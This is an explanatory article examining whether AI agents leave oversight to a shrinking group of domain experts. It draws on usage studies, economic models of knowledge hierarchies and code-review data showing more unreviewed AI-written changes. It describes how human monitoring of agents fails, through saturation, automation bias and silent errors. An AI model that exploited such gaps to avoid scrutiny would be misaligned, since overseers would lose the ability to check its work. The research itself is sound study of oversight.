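# Whether AI agents concentrate oversight in fewer domain experts

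## What it takes for a person to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little instruction. A person states a goal in plain language, such as finding and fixing the cause of a slow web page, and the agent plans the steps, runs programs, edits files and returns a result. Human oversight is what people do to make sure that the result is fit for use and that the agent did no harm in reaching it. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and guidelines for deploying AI commonly call for a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. Both the law and the guidelines assume that people able to do this checking are available.

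Agents may change the supply of people who can oversee them. They take over tasks through which people used to learn a subject and keep their knowledge fresh, and they produce more output to check. Whether this leaves oversight to a smaller group of experts, and whether that group could become too small, depends on several separate questions of fact.

### The work of checking

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a language model that turns a goal into a plan and a layer of connected software that carries the plan out.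 A person who uses an agent therefore delegates decisions about how to do the work as well as the work itself. The agent can misread the goal, or make a good plan and carry it out badly.

Oversight begins before the agent starts work. Whoever sets the task plans it with the agent and decides which files it may touch, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask. While the agent works, someone can monitor its actions. Afterwards, someone can review the output and reconstruct the steps behind it. At any stage, a person can correct the agent, undo its work or shut it down.

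All this takes time. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, roughly the length of a research paper. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving every action becomes impossible as tasks lengthen, and people should decide at set points chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is.

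Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve its actions less often as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share passes 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that somebody was watching. About a sixth of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and interruption rates don't include errors that nobody noticed.

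Agents have shifted people's work from execution, which is producing a first version of something, toward evaluation, which is judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an AI classifier sorted the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. It attributed to people about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. The agent now does most of the execution, but someone still has to evaluate the result.

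Checking an agent's work can be quicker than doing it, but it takes much of the same knowledge. Passi and Singh watched a computational biology laboratory test agents on its own routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. The agent's figures fell within the scientists' tolerance. When the team checked the steps, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A programmer who knew no biology might have accepted it.

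Such a judgement requires a domain expert, meaning someone with deep working knowledge of the task's subject, whatever their job title. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and spots the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. The accountant is the expert for that task. Even a senior engineer is a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar language.

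### Oversight capacity

Oversight capacity is how much AI work people can competently check. It depends on the number of reviewers, the time they have for each item, their chance of catching an error, and their authority to act on what they find. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) compare capacity with oversight demand, the amount of checking the work needs. They define the oversight gap as the difference between that demand and the oversight people actually achieve.

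Having able reviewers does not guarantee oversight, because a firm may skip the review to save money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which computing power lowers the cost of automating a task while the scarcity of experts raises the cost of verifying it, which puts firms under pressure to release work that nobody has checked.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) multiplies the number of items by the reviewer time each one needs; the product must not exceed the reviewer hours available. A team that receives 100 changes a week and needs half an hour to review each must find 50 hours. With fewer hours, reviewers skip some changes or rush through all of them, and either way they catch a smaller share of the errors. There is some evidence for this from patent offices. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, examiners search less and grant more patents,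 and those patents are on average less valid. Naito's general rule is still an uncalibrated hypothesis, but it shows why one round of hiring may not help for long. If the load grows by 30% a year and reviewer hours otherwise stay fixed, doubling those hours offsets 2.6 years of growth.

A reviewer's skill can be measured by two rates. The detection rate is the share of real errors, among the items read, that the reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Rejecting everything would catch every error but would be useless, because it would also flag every sound item. Reviewers who let doubtful items through raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Better knowledge of the subject can improve one rate without worsening the other. False alarms also take time to investigate. If ten of 100 changes contain an error, a reviewer who reads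 them all, catches 70% of the errors and flags 10% of the sound changes will raise seven true alarms and nine false ones, and someone has to investigate all 16.

In an invented example that combines these factors, a team receives 100 changes to a program each week. Its reviewers read 60 of them and catch 70% of the errors in what they read. If errors are spread evenly across the changes, the team catches 60% × 70% = 42% of all errors. Agents then double the number of changes, but the reviewers' hours stay the same, so they still read only 60. The share of errors caught falls to 30% × 70% = 21%. If the reviewers later catch only 50% of the errors in what they read, the share falls to 15%. The last two columns assume one error in every ten changes.

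| Situation | Changes | Read | Detection rate | Share of errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 60 | 70% | 42% | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Volume doubles | 200 | 60 | 70% | 21% | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Skill falls too | 200 | 60 | 50% | 15% | 3.0 | 17.0 |

When volume doubles, the team catches the same number of errors but misses nearly three times as many. Its count of caught errors would not reveal the increase in missed ones, and Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe. Even if a new agent made half as many errors per change, the team in the second row would still miss 7.9, more than at the start. Reviewers who can tell which changes are risky and read those first would do better than any of these figures. Reviewers also need the authority to block a change, because an error they spot but cannot stop does the same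 harm as one nobody saw.

Few teams could fill in such a table for themselves. A team can measure its detection rate directly by planting errors and counting how many get through, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this measure for AI developers. For software that AI systems build and test, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that reviewers also take such tests unaided from time to time. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for these tests. In a controlled study cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would have exposed the fault.

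### What effective oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor well, people must have the relevant information, notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable remedy in the time available. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the AI system fails. A harder form is spotting faulty outputs and deciding whether to override them. The hardest is overriding bad outputs and keeping good ones so reliably that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

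Passi and Singh give a similar list: knowing the system, seeing what it does, having control over it, and intervening in time. They stress that timely intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is no use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into features for intervening, such as pause buttons. Neither team proves that organisations meeting its framework's conditions catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four cases, including hiring and automated insulin delivery, to see whether it clarified who was responsible for what. Passi and Singh take their detailed cases from one laboratory.

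Even an able reviewer with good tools can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to trust an AI system's outputs without enough scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias also misses problems the system does not flag. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for what happens when agents produce more than people can examine. Reviewers receive so many requests that they begin approving them by reflex, possibly long before any failure is visible.

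### The ironies of automation

Gaube and colleagues also point out that using AI systems may erode the expertise people need to oversee them. Bainbridge (1983) raised the same concern about automation in *Ironies of Automation*, writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it failed. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced at running the plant. Operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal.

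Bainbridge added that people develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback, and that they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. The people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and they relied on skills that their successors would have no chance to acquire. Monitoring alone was also unreliable, since even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

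Unlike a control room operator, someone reviewing a contract or program that an agent has finished can take an afternoon over it, if someone pays for the time. Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The points about attention and speed therefore apply best to live monitoring, while those about how knowledge forms and fades apply to any kind of checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's irony now applies in full to agents, whose users must pursue their own goals and supervise the system at the same time. They also distinguish the risk that experts lose a skill from the risk that learners never develop it, which the older debate tended to merge.

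### How the pool of reviewers could shrink

Displacement and concentration are two further processes, alongside deskilling and failure of skill formation. A department of ten radiologists that brings in an AI system to read scans could experience any of the four. In deskilling, all ten stay but become worse at reading scans unaided because they lack practice. In a failure of skill formation, the ten remain as good as ever, but their juniors never read enough scans under supervision to replace them. Displacement occurs if the hospital takes six of the ten off the task because the AI system now does it, although their skills were intact when they left. Concentration occurs if a growing share of the checking falls to a smaller group, such as the two radiologists who sign off all the difficult scans.

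Deskilling lowers the detection rate, though practice may restore it. Displacement immediately reduces the number of reviewers, though the hospital could rehire them for a while. A failure of skill formation does not show until the older radiologists retire, and then it cannot be fixed quickly. Concentration need not reduce capacity on an ordinary day, since the two radiologists who do the reviewing may be the best readers in the building. But the department now depends on their hours and has little cover if one of them leaves.

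The argument that agents will leave oversight to too few experts links these processes together:

1. Agents reward expertise, because people who know the subject get better work out of them.
2. Review gathers on experts, because they can judge that work.
3. Organisations replace other human reviewers with automated checkers, meaning software, often an AI model, that does the checking.
4. Experts who leave execution to agents lose practice and then skill.
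5. Organisations train fewer newcomers, because agents do the work that beginners used to learn on.
6. Tools do not make up for the missing expertise.

If all six premises hold, there may be too few able reviewers for the volume of AI work. Each premise can fail separately. If a working grasp of a subject serves nearly as well as mastery, many people can review, and the work need not fall to a few. Training of new experts could stop while today's experts keep their skills, and the pool would then shrink only as they retire. The second and fourth premises are in tension, since experts who do more of the reviewing get more practice at evaluation. One of the main disputes is whether people can maintain a skill by evaluating work without doing it themselves.

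The conclusion depends most on the sixth premise. If tools let less expert people check well, capacity could grow even if the first five premises are true, though it would be unclear how much human skill would remain if an automated checker failed. The conclusion also compares the pool of overseers with the need for oversight, which may fall if agents make fewer errors. The evidence is stronger for some premises than for others. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find that human work shifts towards specifying and verifying in experiments but barely in labour-market data, and they call the field evidence of deskilling contested.

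## Do AI agents reward deep expertise?

The most direct evidence that people who know a subject get better work out of an agent comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which also supplied the figures on who makes which decisions. The study examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users who seemed to know their subject succeeded about twice as often as users who seemed to be novices, but people with a working grasp of the subject did almost as well as experts. The study did not test whether anyone could find errors the agent had left behind.

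### How Anthropic rated expertise and success

Claude read each transcript and rated the user from novice to expert on a five-level scale by how well they seemed to know the task. It considered how precisely the user framed instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or be corrected by it.

Another classifier judged whether the person had achieved their goal. The strictest measure, verified success, also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a saved change to the program that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic left out the roughly 8% of sessions that had no clear goal.

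Experts might succeed more often only because they choose different tasks. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work on the same subject, came from the same broad group of users (software occupations or others), and had a similar estimated value, based on what the task would cost on a freelance marketplace.

With these controls, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28–33%. Including partial successes, the figures were 77% and 91–92%. Users with more expertise also recovered more often from problems such as an error, a failed test or their own frustration. In sessions with these problems, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

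The recovery figures are harder to interpret than the overall ones. Experts run into trouble less often, and when they do, they tend to be working on something harder, judging by the average estimated value of a troubled session, which roughly doubles from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. The comparison is therefore partly between novices stuck on routine problems and experts stuck on difficult ones, and a freelance price is too coarse a measure of difficulty to correct for this fully.

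Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice prompt led to five actions and 600 words. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the tasks and the users' circumstances. After Anthropic controlled for these, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw figures.

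Occupation mattered less than knowledge of the task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though perhaps only because they are more likely to tell the agent they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

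### Competence brings most of the benefit

Verified success rises by at least 13 percentage points between novice and intermediate users, and by at most five points after that. In troubled sessions, 80–81% at least partly succeed at every level from intermediate to expert. Far more people have a working grasp of a subject than have mastered it, so if a working grasp is enough to direct agents nearly as well as specialists do, many people can direct them well. Agents may add to that number by letting a biologist or an accountant do technical work that used to need a programmer.

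The size of the effect is uncertain because the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript and overlap. For example, a user who asks the agent to run the tests looks more expert and is also more likely to have a passing test in the transcript as evidence of success. The looser measure of success, which doesn't require hard evidence, is less exposed to this problem and shows the same pattern. But it still depends on Claude's reading of the session, and Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers are hard to validate at scale.

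Anthropic also could not see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. It excluded automated runs in which nobody converses with the agent, which make up a substantial share of use. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from a finding that people in every occupation succeed with it, and outsiders cannot check the ratings against the private sessions.

### Directing an agent and checking its work

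Under Anthropic's measure, a session counts as a success if the user got what they asked for, the tests passed and nobody noticed anything wrong. Passi and Singh describe a fruit-fly analysis in which an agent produced an acceptable figure using a faulty method. That session could have counted as a success if the scientists had thanked the agent and moved on. Because they checked the steps and objected, it would have shown signs of failure. Experts therefore get little credit under this measure for the kind of expertise that oversight needs most.

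Anthropic's data show a small gap between intermediate and expert users in directing agents, but they don't establish whether the gap is also small in catching hidden errors. A working grasp of a subject may be enough to notice that a program crashes or a total is absurd, but spotting a plausible result from the wrong method may take deeper knowledge. As agents improve, more of their remaining errors may be of this second kind.

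A widely cited 2024 paper on this question cannot serve as evidence for either side. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool nearly doubled the output of a laboratory's best materials scientists, because they could judge which of its suggestions were promising, but did little for the weakest third. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research and asked for the paper's withdrawal.

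### Evidence that AI helps novices most

Some of the best-known research on AI at work found the opposite of what Anthropic found. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

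In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novice and low-skilled workers at 34%. They suggested that these workers gained because the assistant appeared to spread the best workers' practices to everyone else, which left little to gain for those who already followed them.

Early coding assistants also helped less experienced developers more. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Some of the developers were given an assistant that suggested how to complete their code. Those with access finished 26% more tasks, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 46%). Less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the assistant.

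### Why an agent's autonomy could matter

In both settings, a person did the job and the AI tool made suggestions, whereas Claude Code does much of the job itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) argue that this difference can explain the conflicting results. AI that only advises helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can work alone mainly helps the most knowledgeable.

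Their argument is a mathematical model of how firms divide up work. Each person has a level of knowledge between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who take on tasks. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who help workers with the problems that defeat them. Each request for help takes up a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a task, whether or not the solver turns out to know the answer. A worker with knowledge *z* needs help with a share 1 − *z* of tasks, so one solver can support this many workers:

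*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

If *h* is 0.5 and the workers can solve 60% of problems, a solver can support 1 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 5 of them. Each of the five can then complete any task the solver knows how to do, so a solver's extra knowledge increases the output of five workers.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same level of knowledge, *a*, and can do anything a person with that knowledge can. They assume computing power is plentiful, so there are more agents than people can supervise and some always work unaided. Competition therefore sets an agent's rent at what it produces alone, which is *a*. A solver with knowledge *z* who supervises *n* agents earns *n* × (*z* − *a*).

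Suppose *a* is 0.6. A person with knowledge 0.9 can supervise five agents and earn 5 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.5, where 1 is the value of a completed task. The same person would earn 0.9 working alone. Someone with knowledge 0.7 would earn 0.5 by supervising agents and is better off doing something else. People who do routine work now compete with the agents. They also get worse help, because the best solvers have left to supervise agents.

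If the AI agents can only give advice, they no longer compete with anyone for routine work, and their advice is free because some computing power goes unused. Someone who could solve no problems alone can now complete every task the AI can advise on and keep the full value of that work. Experts don't gain a cheap workforce, and they face competition from the AI as advisers. Total output is lower than with agents that can work alone.

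The table applies these equations to an invented economy in which *h* is 0.5 and people's knowledge is distributed evenly between 0 and 1.

| | No AI | AI advises only (*a* = 0.6) | AI works alone (*a* = 0.6) | AI works alone (*a* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings with knowledge 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Earnings with knowledge 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Earnings with knowledge 0.9 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
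| Earnings with knowledge 1 | 1.58 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Share of people who are solvers | 24% | 10% | 36% | 10% |

The last two columns show what happens as autonomous AI improves. When its knowledge only matches that of the people who did routine work before, it moves some of them into problem solving, and the share of people who are solvers rises from 24% to 36%. Once its knowledge matches that of the former solvers, it moves people from problem solving into routine work, and the share falls to 10%. People with the least knowledge then gain, because they can get expert help cheaply.

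In this model, an expert benefits from being well ahead of the AI. A person with knowledge 0.9 does very well when the AI's knowledge is 0.6, but worse than with no AI when it reaches 0.9. Ide and Talamàs prove that anyone whose knowledge equals the AI's is always worse off than without AI, and that no solver knows less than the AI. If this carried over to oversight, each better AI model would raise the knowledge a person needs to be useful, and today's competent majority could fall below that level.

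The model's result might not carry over to real agents. In the model, an agent asks for help whenever it cannot solve a problem. Real agents also return wrong answers that look finished, and somebody has to find them, so experts could be in more demand than the model implies. The model also puts all knowledge on a single scale. An agent may know more than an accountant about almost everything and still misapply a rule that the accountant knows well. People can be useful reviewers if they know more than the agent about the part it gets wrong, even if they know less overall.

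### Gains by seniority in software

Software is the best place to test the explanation, because developers have used both autocomplete tools and agents, and some of the evidence fits. Sarkar, of the University of Chicago, studied developers on Cursor, a programming platform that introduced a coding agent in November 2024. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter article on the study, each additional 6.6 years of work experience went with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. Less experienced workers had accepted more from the older autocomplete tools. Experienced developers were also more likely to plan the work with the agent before it started, and users who planned first accepted more of its code.

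Sarkar suggests that experienced people specify tasks better, so the agent's output matches what they wanted. That may be right, but people can also accept code they should reject. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they were probably not better judges of it.

The timing of another result fits poorly with Ide and Talamàs's argument. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to more than 30 million code contributions by 160,097 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the United States, newcomers to the site used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced developers for 27%. Comparing the same people over time, they estimate that using AI for 29% of one's code, the US average at the end of 2024, raised senior developers' output by 6.2%, but they found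 no statistically significant effect for early-career developers.

The data stop at the end of 2024, when most coding tools still only offered suggestions or answered questions. If autonomy were the whole explanation, beginners should have gained most. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, which would make the ability to evaluate code valuable even with simple tools. But they measured the number of contributions, not their quality. Cui and colleagues' trials are better evidence of cause and effect because they assigned the assistant at random, but they cover paid work at large companies, not open-source projects.

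Newer tools don't clearly favour experts either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work independently brought it to 180%. The effects were larger for less active developers. This need not contradict Sarkar, because a developer who writes little code may be a beginner or a senior engineer who spends the week in meetings. The number of finished software releases rose by only 30%, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, including review.

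Results for experts also go out of date quickly. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower. When METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, tried to repeat it, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable for this reason, but thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025.

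At Microsoft, seniority affected who tried an agent more clearly than who kept using it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers the company's rollout, early that year, of agents that developers direct by typing commands. Engineers one level above the middle grade had about 22% higher odds of trying GitHub's agent than those in the middle grade, while the two most junior grades had 13–14% lower odds. One developer thought that experienced colleagues could break work into pieces and review the results, whereas juniors "don't know what they don't know". The usage figures do not measure how well either group checks an agent's work.

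Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, distinguishes between how many tasks people finish, how well they do them and how much they understand afterwards. Juniors using AI can finish more tasks while doing them less well and learning less. A beginner's gain in output is therefore weak evidence that they could review an agent's work, and it gives someone else more to check.

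## Is review work gathering on fewer people?

If only experts can check the extra work that agents produce, review may become concentrated on them. Organisations may instead bring in more reviewers, or they may check less thoroughly, leaving some work unread and reading the rest more quickly. The most detailed data so far, from one software company, show mostly less thorough checking, with some spread of review to more people. The evidence that experts carry a growing share of review is weaker.

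### How a knowledge hierarchy divides work

Economists have a standard model of why hard cases end up with a few people. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a firm whose workers face both common and rare problems. Learning to solve any type of problem is costly for the firm, and so is finding someone who already knows the answer. The firm's costs are lowest when workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to an expert who has learned to solve the rare ones.

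Workers ask for help less often if they learn the common problems and leave the rarer ones to an expert. Suppose instead that the expert knows a common type of problem and the workers know a rarer one that costs as much to learn. If they swapped, the firm would solve the same problems for the same training cost, but the workers would ask for help less often. *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a review of the research that followed, calls this arrangement management by exception.

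The number of workers one expert can support is called the span. Garicano's model and Ide and Talamàs's share a formula for it, which assumes one problem per worker in each period. An agent may get through many more tasks than that, so the formula needs another term for volume:

*n* = 1 / (*v* × *h* × (1 − *z*))

Here *n* is the number of agents per expert, *v* is the number of tasks each agent does per day, *h* is the fraction of the expert's day that one exception takes, and *z* is the share of tasks settled without the expert. The numbers in the table are invented, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

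| Situation | *v* | *h* | *z* | Agents per expert | Experts needed for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 50 | 20 |
| Agents settle more tasks alone | 1 | 0.1 | 95% | 200 | 5 |
| The remaining exceptions are harder | 1 | 0.2 | 95% | 100 | 10 |
| Each agent does twice as many tasks | 2 | 0.2 | 95% | 50 | 20 |

Better agents can therefore cut the need for experts by three quarters, but harder exceptions and higher volume can cancel that reduction. Concentration depends on which term rises fastest. If it is *z*, five people can handle every exception and the firm may stop employing the other 15. If it is *v* or *h*, the firm needs more experts, and if it can't find them, the ones it has must work longer or leave some exceptions unexamined. Running more agents has the same effect as giving each agent more tasks.

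Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg add that when experts can support larger teams, people need more knowledge to become experts. In their work, better communication technology makes larger teams possible by lowering *h*. The best experts take on bigger teams, and people who would otherwise have barely qualified as experts become workers instead.

### Errors that nobody passes up

Management by exception fails when an agent returns a wrong answer that looks finished. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots at writing scripts for statistical analysis. The agents removed almost all loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it runs and returns a wrong value. Most of the remaining failures were silent.

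A task that fails silently looks settled, so *z* appears higher than it is. Experts have to look at work that nobody sent them to find such failures. If the expert in the table with 200 agents also spends a hundredth of a day, or about five minutes, checking each settled task, the daily load per agent rises from 0.005 to 0.0145 of the expert's day, and the span falls from 200 agents to 69.

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, add this kind of checking to Garicano's model. Their AI makes mistakes that look like correct answers, and people must spend time checking and correcting its output. The AI either does tasks itself or assists a person, and the firm can use it among its workers or its experts. In all four combinations, the number of workers per expert falls at first as AI improves and rises only later.

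When AI does the routine work, for example, the firm soon needs fewer workers, but its experts get about as many questions as before. Later the firm hires workers who know more, and they check the AI's output and pass less of it to the experts. If the firm instead uses AI to help its experts, it can hire workers who know less, and at first they bring the experts more questions. Demand for experts may therefore hold steady or grow for some time before it falls, as in the model of Ide and Talamàs. Neither model predicts when demand will start to fall.

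*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the single scale of knowledge that both models use, so only the person can solve some problems and only the AI can solve others. There is then no single most knowledgeable group to handle all the exceptions. A firm could have plenty of reviewers overall and still depend on one person for tax questions, which a count of all its reviewers would not show.

### Open-source projects after Copilot

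The best-known evidence that review work is falling increasingly on experts comes from open-source software, where anyone can propose changes. A contributor saves each change as a commit and submits one or more commits as a pull request. An established member of the project reviews the pull request before merging it into the main program.

GitHub released a preview of its coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2021, with support for five programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,699 contributors to Microsoft's open-source projects over the year before the release and the year after. It compared people who worked in the supported languages with those who worked in others, such as Java and C. It defined core contributors as the quarter who had made the most commits before the release.

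Relative to the comparison group, core contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests, reviewed across more projects, and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter of contributors made 43.5% more commits. Submissions also needed slightly more rework, with contributors in the supported languages adding 2.4% more follow-up commits for a given number of pull requests.

The paper also reports that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% relative to other contributors' commits, but this figure is an arithmetic error. The estimate is −0.357 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a fall of about 30% (*e*^(−0.357) − 1). The paper leaves out the minus sign in the exponent. This error does not affect the 19% figure.

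These results suggest that review is gathering on experts, but only slightly. The 6.5% increase amounts to about ten more reviews a year for each core contributor, and the difference from other contributors is statistically significant only by a lenient test. By the paper's estimate, each core contributor also made 164 fewer commits a year, and ten more reviews are unlikely to have taken up all the time those commits would have needed. People who were unusually busy one year tend to be less busy the next, with or without Copilot, and the regression behind the 30% figure does not adjust for this.

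Xu, Medappa and colleagues warn of a "shrinking pool of experts", but they did not measure its size. They defined the core as a fixed quarter of contributors, so that share could not shrink. They also could not see who used Copilot, which at the time only suggested code.

### A company that doubled its output

A mid-sized company that makes customer-support software provides fuller data from the period when agents were in use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their monthly merged pull requests by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of pull requests opened per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

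The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers who reviewed grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

Percentages alone hide how much the total grew. The table applies these shares to a team that started with 100 pull requests.

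| What a pull request received | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but on only about one in eight of the 210 additional ones. The number of pull requests with no human review grew ninefold, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. Reviewers can read a pull request carefully and approve it without commenting, so the table may overstate the loss of scrutiny. Still, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

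Careful review also became slower. Before volume rose sharply, nine in ten of the pull requests that got a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours. At the peak that figure was 114 hours, and in 2026 it was still around 73. The company's overall times recovered because more pull requests bypassed this queue, not because people reviewed faster. In the span formula, the company raised *z* partly by deciding that more changes did not need human review.

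He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers opened more bug fixes after AI-written pull requests than after others, but new features increased by about as much, which suggests that developers were simply busier. Perhaps the skipped reviews had rarely caught anything, or the AI reviewers caught the same faults. The data can't rule out a slower decline, because people revert a change only after they notice a problem. The study also had no records of outages or of how hard the code had become to maintain.

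In this case, review work spread to 50% more people, and checking became less thorough. Whether the work also became concentrated among experts is unknown, because He and colleagues report the seniority of people who write pull requests but not of those who review them. A few people review so much that they distort the monthly averages, but the study does not report whether their share has grown. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so a more cautious firm might see a smaller increase in code and less pressure to skip reviews.

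### What reviewers say has changed

Reviewers at a much larger company describe similar pressure. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Reviewers also said how often they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted, with 47% reporting that it happened more often than before and 19% less often.

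Two trends in the survey may explain why reviews take more effort. Large pull requests had become more common according to 60% of respondents, and less common according to 13%. Almost half said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often. Both problems raise *h*, the time each case takes.

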